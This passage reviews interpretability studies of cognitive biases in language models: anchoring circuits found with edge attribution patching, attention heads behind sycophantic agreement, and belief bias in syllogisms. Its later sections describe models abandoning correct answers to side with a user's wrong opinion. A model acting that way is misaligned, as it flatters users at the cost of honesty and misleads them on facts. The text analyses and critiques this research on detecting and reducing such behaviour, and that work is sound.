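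Other methods change how the gradient is computed. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes relevance patching as still multiplying a gradient by an activation difference, but taking the gradient from a copy of the model with a modified backward pass. Interaction-aware backpropagation changes the gradient to find more faithful circuits. Zhang and Wang found it less accurate than plain attribution patching for individual heads on 12 of 13 tasks, though it could still find better circuits. Researchers may therefore need different methods for studying a single head and for finding a faithful circuit.

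### What a high score supports

A high score from plain attribution patching means that a component's activation differs between two prompts and that a small change in that direction would alter the chosen metric. It does not show that the full change would have the same effect; testing that requires an exact patch. A faithful circuit supports the stronger claim that a set of components and connections together accounts for most of the difference in the metric between the prompts. All of these results apply to the tested prompts and metric, and may not extend to other wordings.

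A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a component plays no part. The gradient may be flat, a backup head may take over when the component is removed, or two opposite effects may cancel. Researchers can test more directly whether a method misses relevant components by applying it to models with a planted shortcut, because they know in advance what it should find.

A high score also doesn't show what a component represents. In the janitor's case, a high-scoring head near the end of the network might carry ethnicity or an income assessment already distorted by ethnicity. Patching the whole head gives the same result in both cases.

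Path patching, which changes the signal along only one connection, can help distinguish the two possibilities. If corrupting only the connection from the income assessment to the head removes most of the bias, the bias probably passes mainly through the distorted assessment. A second set of applications, with the same ethnicity but different incomes, would then show whether the head responds to income in general.

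## An irrelevant number shifts a numerical estimate

In the classic experiment on anchoring, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed people either 10 or 65 and then asked them to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, as *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) recounts. A number from a wheel or a slot machine has no bearing on such a question, so it is much easier to argue that the number should not affect the answer than to argue the same about a user's opinion.

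How far the number shifts a model's estimate depends heavily on what information the model already has about the quantity. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) uses an anchoring index, which is 0 if the estimate doesn't change with the number and 1 if it changes by as much as the number does. The median index was 0 on general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on invented quantities. For an invented quantity, the number is the only information in the prompt, so following it may be rational.

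Some recent models show little anchoring on ordinary facts. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave models a number that was too high or too low by a factor of 1.5 and attributed it to an unrelated random-number generator. The mean anchoring index was small for GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but about 0.95 for Qwen3 8B, a small open model. GPT-6.1 answered so many questions correctly in a pilot round that Jhang dropped the formal anchoring tests for it, so its low index may mostly reflect knowledge of the facts.

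Owusu and colleagues studied Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, models whose internals are open and in which anchoring is easier to find. They used a base version of each and an instruction-tuned version, which has had further training to follow instructions.

### One question, from prompt to metric

The 100 questions come from a collection of human anchoring studies. One question has a true answer of 27 days, a low anchor of 15 and a high anchor of 49. The prompt lists these three values and six others across the range as options, and tells the model to reply with only a letter. By design, the model cannot mention the slot machine, so the bias goes unstated.

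The slot-machine sentence contains 49 in one version of the prompt and 15 in another. Each version has its own control, with Xs in place of the number. The two controls can differ because 49 and 15 may take up different numbers of tokens.

Owusu and colleagues measure behaviour by converting the logits of the nine letters into probabilities and calculating the expected value of the estimate. They average over 20 random orders of the options, then divide the difference between the numbered prompt and its control by the range of the options, which is 34 days for this question. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, high numbers raised the expected estimate by an average of 20.2% of the range, which would be 6.9 days on this question. In the base Llama model, the average was 4.2%, which would be 1.4 days.

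For attribution, they used the logit difference m, which here compares the letter for 27 with the letter for the number the slot machine shows (49 or 15). Using 20 orders of the option list would have taken too much compute here, so they used four rotations, which gives 400 prompt pairs for low numbers and 400 for high ones.

### Checking the metric before attributing anything

The logit difference m is convenient because it involves only two letters and has a simple gradient, but it can change while the estimate hardly moves. Suppose 27 days starts out a million times as likely as 49 days and ends up a thousand times as likely. Then m falls by 6.9, but the expected estimate rises by only about half an hour. Because m ignores the other seven options, a shift towards 35 or 40 days could also raise the estimate and leave m unchanged.

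An attribution method would return a ranked list of edges in either case, because it only breaks down the change in the chosen metric. Owusu and colleagues therefore first checked that their task produces anchoring, that m falls when the number appears, and that m falls most where the estimate shifts most. They used a rank correlation for the last check, which is 1 if the two orderings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

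| Model | Shift in estimate, % of range (low / high number) | Mean change in m (low / high) | Rank correlation (low / high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | −11.2 / +13.4 | −1.28 / −2.29 | 0.47 / 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | −14.1 / +20.2 | −3.69 / −7.10 | 0.29 / 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.5 / +4.2 | −0.12 / −0.31 | 0.33 / 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | −6.3 / +2.3 | −0.78 / −1.41 | 0.34 / 0.18 |

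Every average has the expected sign, but five of the eight correlations are below 0.5. For instruction-tuned Llama with high numbers, the correlation is only 0.18, so the size of the fall in m barely predicts how far the estimate moved in that setting.

This may be because much of a high number's effect on this model doesn't look like a pull towards the number. In the behavioural results, high numbers moved about 16% of the model's probability between options, but they raised the expected estimate by just 2.3% of the range, and the estimate rose on only 65 of the 100 questions.

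Owusu and colleagues still use m, arguing that it consistently moves in the right direction, and describe their circuits as circuits for this one measure of anchoring. That seems reasonable for the base models with high numbers, where the correlations are above 0.7, but less so for instruction-tuned Llama. They mention the shift in expected value as a possible alternative. Since the expected value is a smooth function of the nine logits, gradient methods could attribute it directly, which would avoid much of the problem.

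### How faithful the circuits are

The next table gives the area under the faithfulness curve (CPR, where higher is better) as a range across the four models.

| What the method scores | Low number | High number |
|---|---|---|
| Components, single gradient | 0.361–0.659 | 0.455–0.671 |
| Components, averaged gradients | 0.650–0.714 | 0.602–0.657 |
| Edges, single gradient (EAP) | 0.840–0.958 | 0.844–0.946 |
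| Edges, averaged gradients (EAP-IG) | 0.915–0.971 | 0.953–0.971 |

Random sets of edges scored between 0.25 and 0.33. The lower figure is practically the minimum. The curve has to reach 1 when every edge is kept, and the calculation joins the last two points with a straight line, so a circuit that recovered nothing even with half of all edges would still score 0.25. The worst component-level result, 0.361, is therefore not far above chance.

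Owusu and colleagues conclude that anchoring is better understood through pathways between components than through isolated "biased" components. The gap between edge and component methods is large, but it may not be specific to anchoring, since edge methods also did better on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark tasks, which didn't involve irrelevant numbers.

High faithfulness also can't make up for a weak metric. EAP-IG reached a faithfulness of 0.953 for instruction-tuned Llama with high numbers, the setting where m barely tracks behaviour. Owusu and colleagues computed faithfulness only on m, so we don't know how much of the shift in the estimate itself these circuits would undo.

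### Where the edges are

Owusu and colleagues added up the absolute EAP-IG scores of the edges leaving each layer. The scores are spread over the middle and late layers in both Qwen models, but in both Llama models they are concentrated earlier and fall sharply after the middle. Within each model, the profiles for low and high numbers are almost identical, with correlations above 0.99.

Such close agreement could mean that the models process low and high numbers through the same pathway. It could also reflect where a given model does most of its computation on any multiple-choice question, since the profile sums over all edges. An unrelated task in the same format would help distinguish these explanations, but the study doesn't include one.

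Edges between two attention components make up 95–96% of all scored edges, but only 68–80% of the highest-scoring 5%, which form the circuit. Edges connecting attention to MLP blocks make up under 5% of all scored edges but 18–31% of the circuit, while edges between two MLP blocks stay below 1%. So MLP blocks seem to take part mainly by exchanging information with attention heads. These counts do not show what any edge computes, for example whether a head copies the number 49 or compares it with the options.

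### Low and high numbers, base and tuned models

When each circuit keeps 5% of the model's edges, a model's low-number and high-number circuits share 66–71% of their edges. Two random sets of that size would share about 5%. Circuits from the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model share nearly as many, 64–66%. Circuits that overlap only partly can still perform the same computation, so Owusu and colleagues also tested whether a circuit found in one setting works in another.

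Over the whole range of circuit sizes, circuits found in one setting also work well in the other. Circuits swapped between low and high numbers score 0.93–0.98, within 0.04 of the circuits found in the matching setting, and circuits swapped between the base and tuned versions of a model score 0.90–0.99. Small circuits are less reliable. The table below gives faithfulness with 5% of edges kept, where 1 is perfect. "Sibling" means the other version of the same model, base or tuned.

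| Model and number tested | Its own circuit | Own circuit for the other number | Sibling's circuit, same number | Sibling's circuit, other number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, low | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.291 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, low | 0.890 | 1.743 | 1.863 | 1.044 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, low | 0.678 | 0.689 | 0.405 | 0.667 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, low | 0.408 | 0.807 | 0.166 | 0.540 |
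| Qwen2.5 7B, high | 0.998 | 0.991 | 1.103 | 0.442 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, high | 1.066 | 0.461 | 0.875 | 1.038 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, high | 0.856 | 0.874 | 1.000 | 0.561 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, high | 0.864 | 0.641 | 0.571 | 0.568 |

The clearest failure is in base Qwen with low numbers, where the model's own circuit recovers 0.917 of the change in m but the circuit from the instruction-tuned version recovers only 0.291. Owusu and colleagues take results like this to mean that instruction tuning keeps the broad pathway but changes which edges matter most. They suggest that anyone intervening on a circuit to reduce anchoring should recheck the circuit after further training.

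But if tuning had only rerouted the effect of low numbers, there would be no obvious reason for the sibling's high-number circuit to come closer to 1 than its low-number circuit, as it does in all four low-number rows. The tuned Qwen model's high-number circuit, for example, recovers 0.777 in the same setting where its low-number circuit recovers 0.291. The low-number rankings may just be noisier, since low numbers change m by at most roughly half as much as high ones in every model, which leaves a weaker signal to attribute. Repeating the ranking on different halves of the questions would show how much of the failure is due to noise.

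Values far above 1 are failures too. At 1.863, the patched model favours the correct answer over the anchor much more strongly than it does on the control prompt. Some activations outside the circuit must therefore reduce the anchor's effect when the number is present, at least in combination with the circuit. Owusu and colleagues cap every value at 1 before averaging, so the CPR scores and the average transfer scores don't show these failures. For example, tuned Qwen's average transfer score of 0.730 between low and high numbers counts a value of 1.743 as a perfect result.

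Both comparisons also use a string of Xs as the control, so an edge that responds to any number would score highly for both low and high numbers and help the circuits transfer. Comparing the 15 prompt directly with the 49 prompt would cancel out such edges and keep those that depend on the number's value.

The circuits aren't especially small, either. With 1% of edges kept, circuits swapped between low and high numbers recover only 0.025 to 0.365 of the effect on average, depending on the model.

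### What the multiple-choice format may have created

In the human experiments, a high number usually raises people's estimates without becoming their answer, but in this task the number is always one of the options. A model could raise the logit for 49 just because 49 appears twice in the prompt, through heads that match repeated text, without doing any estimation. This would count as anchoring under the metric and would also shift the expected value. Removing 49 from the options while keeping it in the slot-machine sentence would test for this, but m would then need a new definition.

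The number of options also matters. Owusu and colleagues repeated the behavioural test with two to nine options and counted the questions on which the low number lowered the estimate *and* the high number raised it.

| Model | 2 options | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 86% | 76% | 83% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 38% | 40% | 42% | 52% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27% | 55% | 80% | 90% | 93% |
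| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 2% | 12% | 40% | 58% | 66% |

With two options, the average effect in instruction-tuned Qwen reverses. The high number lowers the expected estimate by 42.1% of the range and the low number raises it by 10.5%. With three options, the high number still lowers it by 12.0%, while the low number has almost no effect. Owusu and colleagues do not explain the reversal. Perhaps a tuned model treats a conspicuous, irrelevant number as a distractor and avoids the matching option, which would have a big effect when there is only one other option.

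They chose nine options partly because the expected pattern is most consistent at or near that number. This is reasonable, since studying a mechanism requires an effect to trace. But the circuits therefore come from a format in which the effect has the expected sign, and nobody has checked whether the same edges carry the reversed effect. Even with nine options, the two tuned models show the full pattern on only 58% and 66% of questions.

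Position bias is less of a worry here. Four rotations of nine options don't put every value in every position, but each numbered prompt and its control use the same order, so a fixed preference for one letter should largely cancel out. In *Anchored Answers*, Li and Gao (2025) traced a position bias inside GPT-2. Their "anchored" refers to an option's place in the list, not to a number.

Anchoring also occurs outside multiple-choice questions. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, asked models for free numerical answers after irrelevant sentences, such as one about a slot machine stopping on 114. They counted a question as anchored if the answers changed significantly and by more than 20% on average, a loose criterion that also counts changes away from the irrelevant number. By this standard, 29% of questions were anchored in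 Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 35% in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, compared with 5% in Qwen3 235B with reasoning switched on.

The answer format can greatly change the size of the effect. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, the index fell from 0.95 to 0.34 in Qwen3 8B but rose from 0.04 to 0.20 in gpt-oss-120b. A circuit found with lettered options may therefore not explain free answers.

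### Other attempts to locate anchoring

Huang, Bie and colleagues also studied the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one of the four models in the later study. They used activation patching on ten questions that had already produced anchoring. Six of these first asked whether the answer was higher or lower than some number, and four contained an irrelevant number. The researchers added noise to the embeddings of selected words, then restored the clean activation at one word and one layer at a time. They measured how much closer each restoration brought the model's output distribution to the original one.

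Restoring the number, or the words "higher" and "lower", helped only before the middle layers, and generally no more than restoring the subject of the question. The researchers concluded that anchoring is shallow. The early peak in Owusu and colleagues' Llama results is partly consistent with this, but the later peak in Qwen suggests that the pattern depends on the model family.

The two studies measure different things, however. Huang, Bie and colleagues restored activations at the position of the number itself. Once attention heads have copied the number to later positions, restoring it at its original position has little effect, even if late layers still use the copy. We would therefore expect an early effect at that position for almost any word that affects the answer. Noise also destroys the meaning of the words, so the experiment mainly shows which words the model needs to reproduce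 its answer and does not isolate the shift that the number causes. With ten questions, the layer pattern is only suggestive.

Valencia-Clavijo attributes anchoring to parts of the prompt and explicitly makes no claim about internal mechanisms. The prompt has four fields: a scene, a comparison question, the question to be answered, and the number. Valencia-Clavijo ran six small models on all 16 combinations of present and missing fields and scored the number by its Banzhaf value. This is the average change in an answer's log-probability when the number is added to each of the eight combinations of the other fields. The calculation is exact and avoids the errors of a gradient estimate, but removing fields turns some of the prompts into odd fragments.

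Behaviour and attribution often did not match. In GPT-Neo 125M, higher numbers usually raised the estimate but lowered the number's attribution score. The metric is probably the reason again. Valencia-Clavijo averages the Banzhaf values over all 101 possible answers from 0% to 100%, with equal weight. If a high number makes 65% more likely and 10% less likely by the same amount in log-probability, the estimate rises but the two contributions cancel in the average. If it makes every answer a little more likely, the score rises but the estimate doesn't change. Weighting the average by the numerical value of each answer would bring the score closer to the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

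In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction for judgement biases in the residual streams of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, grouping anchoring with three other biases. Their first probe was over 99% accurate, but it detected a debiasing instruction that appeared in only one of the two prompts. They then gave both prompts instructions of the same form, one encouraging reliance on a mental shortcut and the other discouraging it, and a probe was 99.8% accurate for judgement biases. The prompts still differ in wording, so this probe may also be detecting the instruction rather than the bias.

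They then subtracted the direction from the model's activations, which reduced biased responses by 27.9% on average across the two models. The best results came from layer 15 of 80 in Llama and layer 0 in Qwen. This doesn't match the later peak that Owusu and colleagues found in smaller Qwen models, but the search covered only three early layers in each model. In Qwen, the intervention also lowered scores on general benchmarks by 19 percentage points. Random directions reduced bias as well, and across all the biases tested the learned directions did only 1.6% better, so most of the reduction probably comes from disturbing the model rather than from removing anything specific to anchoring.

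## A user's opinion overrides a correct answer

A user who writes "I believe the answer is (B)" can shift a model's answer much as an irrelevant number shifts an estimate, although the user's opinion may be useful evidence. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside a model when a user's wrong opinion makes it abandon an answer it otherwise gets right. They call this sycophantic agreement. They analysed Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B, and the layer numbers and scores below are for Llama unless another model is named.

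### Three prompts for one question

The questions have four options and come from the science, medicine and engineering subjects of MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. The correct answer to one of them is helium, option D. Chen and colleagues use three versions of each prompt:

- The plain prompt contains only the question and its options, and the model answers D.
- The deceptive prompt adds the user's opinion that the answer is B, hydrogen, and the model answers B.
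- The label-swapped prompt contains no opinion. The letters B and D change places while the texts stay where they are, so helium is now option B, and the model correctly answers B.

The third prompt serves as a control because the first two differ in more than the bias. The output changes from D to B, so any component that helps output the chosen letter gets a high score, regardless of why the model chose it. Such a component should also score highly when the plain prompt is compared with the label-swapped one, where the letter changes without any bias. A component that carries the user's opinion should matter only in the deceptive prompt. Owusu and colleagues had no such control, so the anchoring circuits they found may include edges that only help output a letter.

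To select questions that the model clearly knew, Chen and colleagues required it to answer correctly and keep choosing the correct text through every swap of letters and every swap of texts. They then kept only the questions on which it yielded to at least one wrong opinion, which for Llama were 32.8% of those that passed the earlier tests. If several wrong opinions worked, they used the one with the strongest effect, so their results describe the model at its most suggestible.

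The prompts also supply the start of the model's reply, "I believe the answer is (". The next token is therefore the answer, and the model has no room to mention the user's influence.

### The opinion arrives before the answer

The researchers first applied the logit lens to the last token of the prompt. This method decodes an intermediate residual stream as if it were the final one. Up to layer 16, the probability of each of the four letters stayed close to 25%. After that, the probability of the correct letter rose sharply in the plain run, and the probability of the user's letter rose in the deceptive run.

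The logit lens can't detect an opinion that is present in some other form than a letter ready for output. Chen and colleagues therefore used activation patching. They replaced the stream at the last token with its value from the plain run, one layer at a time, and measured how far the original answer returned:

(Δ_patched − Δ_target) / (Δ_plain − Δ_target).

Here Δ is the logit of the plain run's answer minus the logit of the changed answer, and the target is the deceptive or label-swapped run. The score is 0 if patching has no effect and 1 if it fully restores the original preference.

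In the label-swapped run, the score stayed near zero through layer 16 and jumped at layer 17, but in the deceptive run it began to rise around layer 12. Information that causes the wrong answer is therefore present at the last token several layers before the model retrieves any answer. The layer where retrieval begins doesn't depend much on the cut-off, and Mistral and Gemma have similar boundaries, after layers 17 and 27 respectively.

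### Separating the heads that carry the opinion

Chen and colleagues then patched the output of one attention head at a time. Among the late heads, from layer 17 on, those that mattered in the deceptive run also mattered in the label-swapped run, with a correlation of 0.85. These heads seem to deliver answers in general. Among the early heads, the correlation was only 0.26, and several had large effects only in the deceptive run.

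Particular early heads have a large effect when there is an opinion and almost none in the label-swapped run, where only the letters change. This is better evidence than the low correlation, which is weak by itself because a correlation with something that barely varies will often be low.

The label swap also can't distinguish a head that responds to opinions from one that simply selects between answer texts, because the model still chooses helium after the swap but chooses a different text in the deceptive run. Probes help to rule out the simple selector. A classifier could read the user's wrong answer from the early heads' outputs in the deceptive run, but it could not read the correct answer well in either run. A simple selector would presumably encode helium in the plain run. The late heads encoded whichever answer the model then gave.

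The early heads might output the answer itself, hydrogen, or only a pointer to the user's preferred option. To test this, the researchers moved a head's output from one trivia question to an unrelated one, where each prompt included a different wrong opinion from the user. Moving a late head's output made the first question's wrong answer much more likely on the second question. Moving an early head's output had about a fifth of that effect, which is consistent with a pointer that means little outside its original prompt.

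### Removing the opinion heads

Before patching, the models answered every selected question sycophantically. Patching four early heads together reduced the share of sycophantic answers to 13.5% in Llama. Patching had to cover more heads in Mistral and Gemma, so the signal is less sparse in those models. The table also shows the effect of removing single heads by setting their output to zero.

| Model | Sycophantic answers left after patching | Largest gain in accuracy with the opinion, one head removed | Largest loss without the opinion, one head removed |
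|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.5% (4 heads) | 44 points | 6 points |
| Mistral 7B | 18.6% (10 heads) | 16.0 points | 4.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 23.0% (10 heads), 13.1% (20 heads) | 17.8 points | 5.3 points |

Patching removes only what the opinion changed in a head, but it requires a copy of the prompt without the opinion. Ablation doesn't need that copy, so it is closer to a practical remedy, but it also removes everything else the head does. When Chen and colleagues ablated heads cumulatively, removing a small set eliminated most of Llama's sycophantic answers and reduced plain accuracy only slightly.

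This result probably looks somewhat better than it is. The researchers ranked the heads by the same two accuracies that the test reports. The model also always answers these questions incorrectly when the user's opinion is included, so almost any disturbance could improve its accuracy in that condition.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, tested four misleading cues: a user's suggested answer, a fake earlier answer by the model, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and an example with a wrong label. In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, patching eight selected heads reversed 69–92% of the answers the cues had changed. Patching eight random heads, which shows how much disturbance alone can achieve, reversed at most 8%. The same few heads were involved in all four cues.

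However, Gupta and colleagues selected heads by how many answers each one reversed. That ranking can't distinguish heads that carry a cue from heads that output the answer letter. Since the model ends by outputting a letter under all four biases, part of the shared circuit may be ordinary answer retrieval.

### Other ways of expressing the opinion

The opinion in the main experiment uses the same words as the start of the reply, so an induction head, which continues repeated text, could produce the letter B. Chen and colleagues checked for this in two ways. First, they found that none of the ten strongest opinion heads met the usual criteria for an induction head. Second, they replaced the letter with a description that shares no content words with the option, such as "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars", and compared the early heads' effects in this and other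 formats with those in the original.

| Format | Correlation with the original format | Top ten heads in common |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form trivia answer | 0.85 | 8 |
| Opinion given after the model has answered | 0.73 | 8 |
| Description instead of a letter | 0.86 | 8 |
| "Are you sure?", with no answer proposed | 0.27 | 4 |

The trivia result means the heads do more than track option letters, but it doesn't show how much they contribute to sycophancy in free-form answers, because the researchers compared rankings of heads and scored only the first token of each answer. Gupta and colleagues found that their own multiple-choice circuit played only a modest role in free-form sycophancy.

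The effect of asking "Are you sure?" depends on largely different heads from the effect of stating an opinion. Several of these heads encode the model's original, correct answer after the user expresses doubt, and restoring their earlier output brings that answer back. Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress the original answer, which is plausible given both findings. Mistral also used largely different heads in the two cases. Gemma changed its answer on only 0.8% of questions, which left 12 examples, too few to analyse. A remedy that targets the opinion heads may therefore do little when a user only expresses doubt.

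### Before and after instruction tuning

Seven of the ten strongest early heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are also among the top ten in the base model. Tuning raises their average effect from 0.051 to 0.116 but leaves the late heads almost unchanged. Chen and colleagues infer that tuning amplifies the components that carry an opinion.

Chen and colleagues tested the base model in plain text and the tuned model in its chat format, and Gupta and colleagues found that the format strongly affects how often a model yields to the user. When both versions were tested in plain text, the tuned models were significantly less likely to follow cues in four of six model families. Copying the base model's query and output weights for the important attention heads into a tuned model barely changed how often it yielded. Fine-tuning a base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, with no misleading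 cues, was enough to make it yield in chat format. The larger effects that Chen and colleagues measured may therefore come partly from the chat format, or from other layers that feed these heads.

### Attention maps can confuse effects with causes

An attention map shows how much weight a head gives to each earlier token. It needs no intervention on the model, but it can mislead a search for the heads behind a bias. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) tested Gemma 2 9B on 948 situations with social pressure to agree, telling it to respond as a warm, ingratiating, conflict-avoiding or neutral person. Head 12 in layer 26 shifted its attention more than any other head they examined, but removing it barely changed the output.

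An attention head computes its weights from the residual stream, so if earlier layers have written a signal to agree with the user into the stream, a later head's weights can change. This affects the answer only if the head copies meaningfully different information from the tokens it now attends to more, and a later component uses that information. In this study, probes could tell the four personas apart perfectly from layer 14 onward, well before layer 26.

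The map can also miss a head that matters. Five measures of attention patterns and one of output size all failed to flag head 7 in layer 30, but removing it disrupted the warm persona's responses 2.34 times as much as those of the other two agreeable personas.

Ablation can miss heads too, because other parts of the model can compensate. When Jain and colleagues removed six important heads together, the disruption was only about a fifth of the sum of their separate effects. The study also covers only one model, and it tests playing assigned characters, which may differ from yielding to a user on a question of fact.

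Attention shifts can also cause wrong answers. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) studied factual questions preceded by a persuasive argument for a wrong option. In Llama 3 8B, one head in layer 17 had by far the largest effect. Replacing its whole output with the output from a neutral prompt raised the probability of the correct answer by 47.3 percentage points. Replacing only its attention pattern, while leaving the information at each token unchanged, raised it by 42.1 points. This head copies whichever option it attends to, so its attention determines the answer.

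That head is in the layer where Chen and colleagues found that answer retrieval begins in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, so it is probably one of the heads that deliver answers. The two studies disagree about what redirects it. Sun, Kong and colleagues found that earlier heads read keywords in the argument and alter a feature at the options' tokens, whereas Chen and colleagues found the opinion at the last token of the prompt.

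The order of the text may explain this, since each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Sun, Kong and colleagues place the argument before the options, so it can change how the model represents the options. In the wording that Chen and colleagues used for the base model, the opinion comes after the options, so it can't affect those representations.

### Heads chosen by probes

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, used classifiers called probes to choose where to intervene. They asked Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B factual questions, replied "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and trained the probes to recognise activations from conversations in which the model abandoned a correct answer. They then steered the model by shifting its activations along the direction each probe had learned.

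| Where the researchers steered | Correct answers abandoned, Gemma 3 | Correct answers abandoned, Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| MLP blocks | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

In Gemma, probes reached 97.3% accuracy on MLP blocks and 99.6% on the residual stream, but steering those activations had no effect. Probe accuracy was therefore a poor predictor of which activations would change the behaviour when steered.

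The evidence for the attention heads is much stronger in Llama than in Gemma. The percentages fit a test set of about 164 questions. If so, Gemma went from abandoning 35 of 86 answers to abandoning 31 of 90, a difference that could easily be chance. Steering also helped less on other questions. On MMLU, it reduced the rate at which Llama abandoned answers from 63.9% to 58.8%, while instructing the model to stay truthful reduced it to 58.3%.

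Genadi and colleagues also report that the selected heads attend strongly to the user's doubt and to the model's own apology. They measured this attention from the tokens of the apology and the second answer, after the model had begun to yield, so the attention could be an effect of yielding rather than a cause. They describe the patterns only as a "diagnostic correlation".

Some of the changed answers were corrections. Without steering, Gemma corrected about 24% of its wrong answers after the user's challenge. The published accuracies imply that this share rose to about 39% with steering, while in Llama it fell from about 25% to 22%. Steering therefore doesn't seem to have worked just by making the models less likely to change their answers, though these shares are rough because there were so few questions.

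### When yielding is reasonable

The user in the deceptive prompt is always wrong, but the model has no access to that fact. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* proposes judging a change of answer by the support available at the time rather than by whether the new answer is correct. By that standard, a model can be justified in adopting a wrong answer from a reliable source.

Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 90% and the user's option 9%. The user picks the right option out of four with probability r, independently of the model, and spreads mistakes evenly over the other three. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the user's option become

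(0.09 / 0.90) × 3r / (1 − r).

These odds exceed 1 only if r is above 10/13, or about 77%. If the model instead gives each wrong option 3.3%, the user has to be right more than 90% of the time. Chen and colleagues used the wrong opinion with the strongest effect, which is probably often the model's second choice, so a less reliable user could justify the switch. But their prompts don't indicate how reliable the user is, and we can't tell how confident a model should be from whether it follows the correct text through every swap. So although their design identifies what carries the opinion, it can't determine how much weight the opinion deserves.

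*Pander Score* (2026) avoids this problem by using factual questions on which users are unlikely to have evidence that the model lacks, and by filtering out prompts that introduce any. A patient who believes a doctor's diagnosis would not count as sycophantic under this approach. Sun, Kong and colleagues instead instruct the model that the user's arguments and confidence "must not determine your answer", so yielding breaks that instruction even if the argument has some merit. Llama 3 8B still gave a wrong answer after 46.7% of the arguments on questions it had answered correctly.

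A third approach is to vary who holds the opinion. *BASIL* compares a belief attributed to an unspecified person with the same belief attributed to the user. If the prompt gives no reason to trust the user more, the evidence can hardly justify a larger shift towards the user's belief. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* found that models did shift more towards the user. However, telling them that only an independent grader would see their answers made little difference, which counts against the idea that they yield mainly to please the reader.

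A model that rarely adopts a user's answer can also rarely adopt one from a trustworthy source. In the same study, the user's suggested answer was right half the time, and Claude Opus 5 adopted it in 21% of cases, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the answer came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. Much of the apparent difference in sycophancy comes from Opus 5's general tendency to keep its original answer.

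Internal evidence also suggests that models use some of the same components for sycophancy and for accepting justified corrections. When the researchers removed a small set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models, the models also became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. Sun, Kong and colleagues found the same overlap in individual attention heads. They used questions that a short context leaves open and a longer one settles. Replacing the main persuasion head's output on the short version with its output on the longer one produced the justified answer in 44.6% of cases in Llama 3 8B and 47.4% in Gemma 3 12B, but in at most 6% in Qwen3 4B.

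Some of the effect seems to depend on the user specifically. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) patched the internal representation of who had made a claim, changing it from an outside source to the user, and this closed about 55–60% of the gap between their effects. In *No Matter Who You Are*, Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) strengthened a learned feature linked to conversational context in Gemma 2 9B Instruct, and the rate at which the model reversed correct answers under challenge rose from 75.5% to 85.1%. They conclude that sycophancy depends on having someone to address, and that only post-trained models show the effect. Their results for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B fit this less well, since steering the model away from conversational context reduced its reversal rate from 47.8% to 29.4%.

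The same methods could test whether the opinion heads respond to evidence. Researchers could state how often the user has been right before, include correct opinions on questions that the model gets wrong, and repeat the patching at each level of reliability. If the heads had a larger effect when the user had been right more often, they would be representing something like the strength of the evidence. If the effect were the same for a user who is right 30% of the time and one who is right 95% of the time, that would be much stronger evidence of a bias than wrong answers alone.

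## A believable conclusion is taken for a valid one

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows. The irrelevant factor comes from the model's own knowledge, not from a number or an opinion in the prompt. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. Validity and truth can come apart, as in these two syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion):

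- All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore, roses are flowers.
- All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore, whales walk.

The conclusion about roses is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises, since the same form of argument would also show that cats are flowers. The argument about whales is valid, and its conclusion is false because one of its premises is false. A reasoner with belief bias tends to accept the argument about roses and reject the one about whales. By definition, validity doesn't depend on plausibility, so there is no need to argue about norms or a user's reliability.

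In a 1983 experiment by the psychologist Jonathan Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) reported similar behaviour in the language models of the time, using new syllogisms that the models could not have seen in training. A content effect is any influence of a problem's subject matter on logical reasoning. Both people and models tended to accept believable conclusions whether or not they followed from the premises, but most were more sensitive to validity when the conclusion was unbelievable.

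### How much of the bias remains

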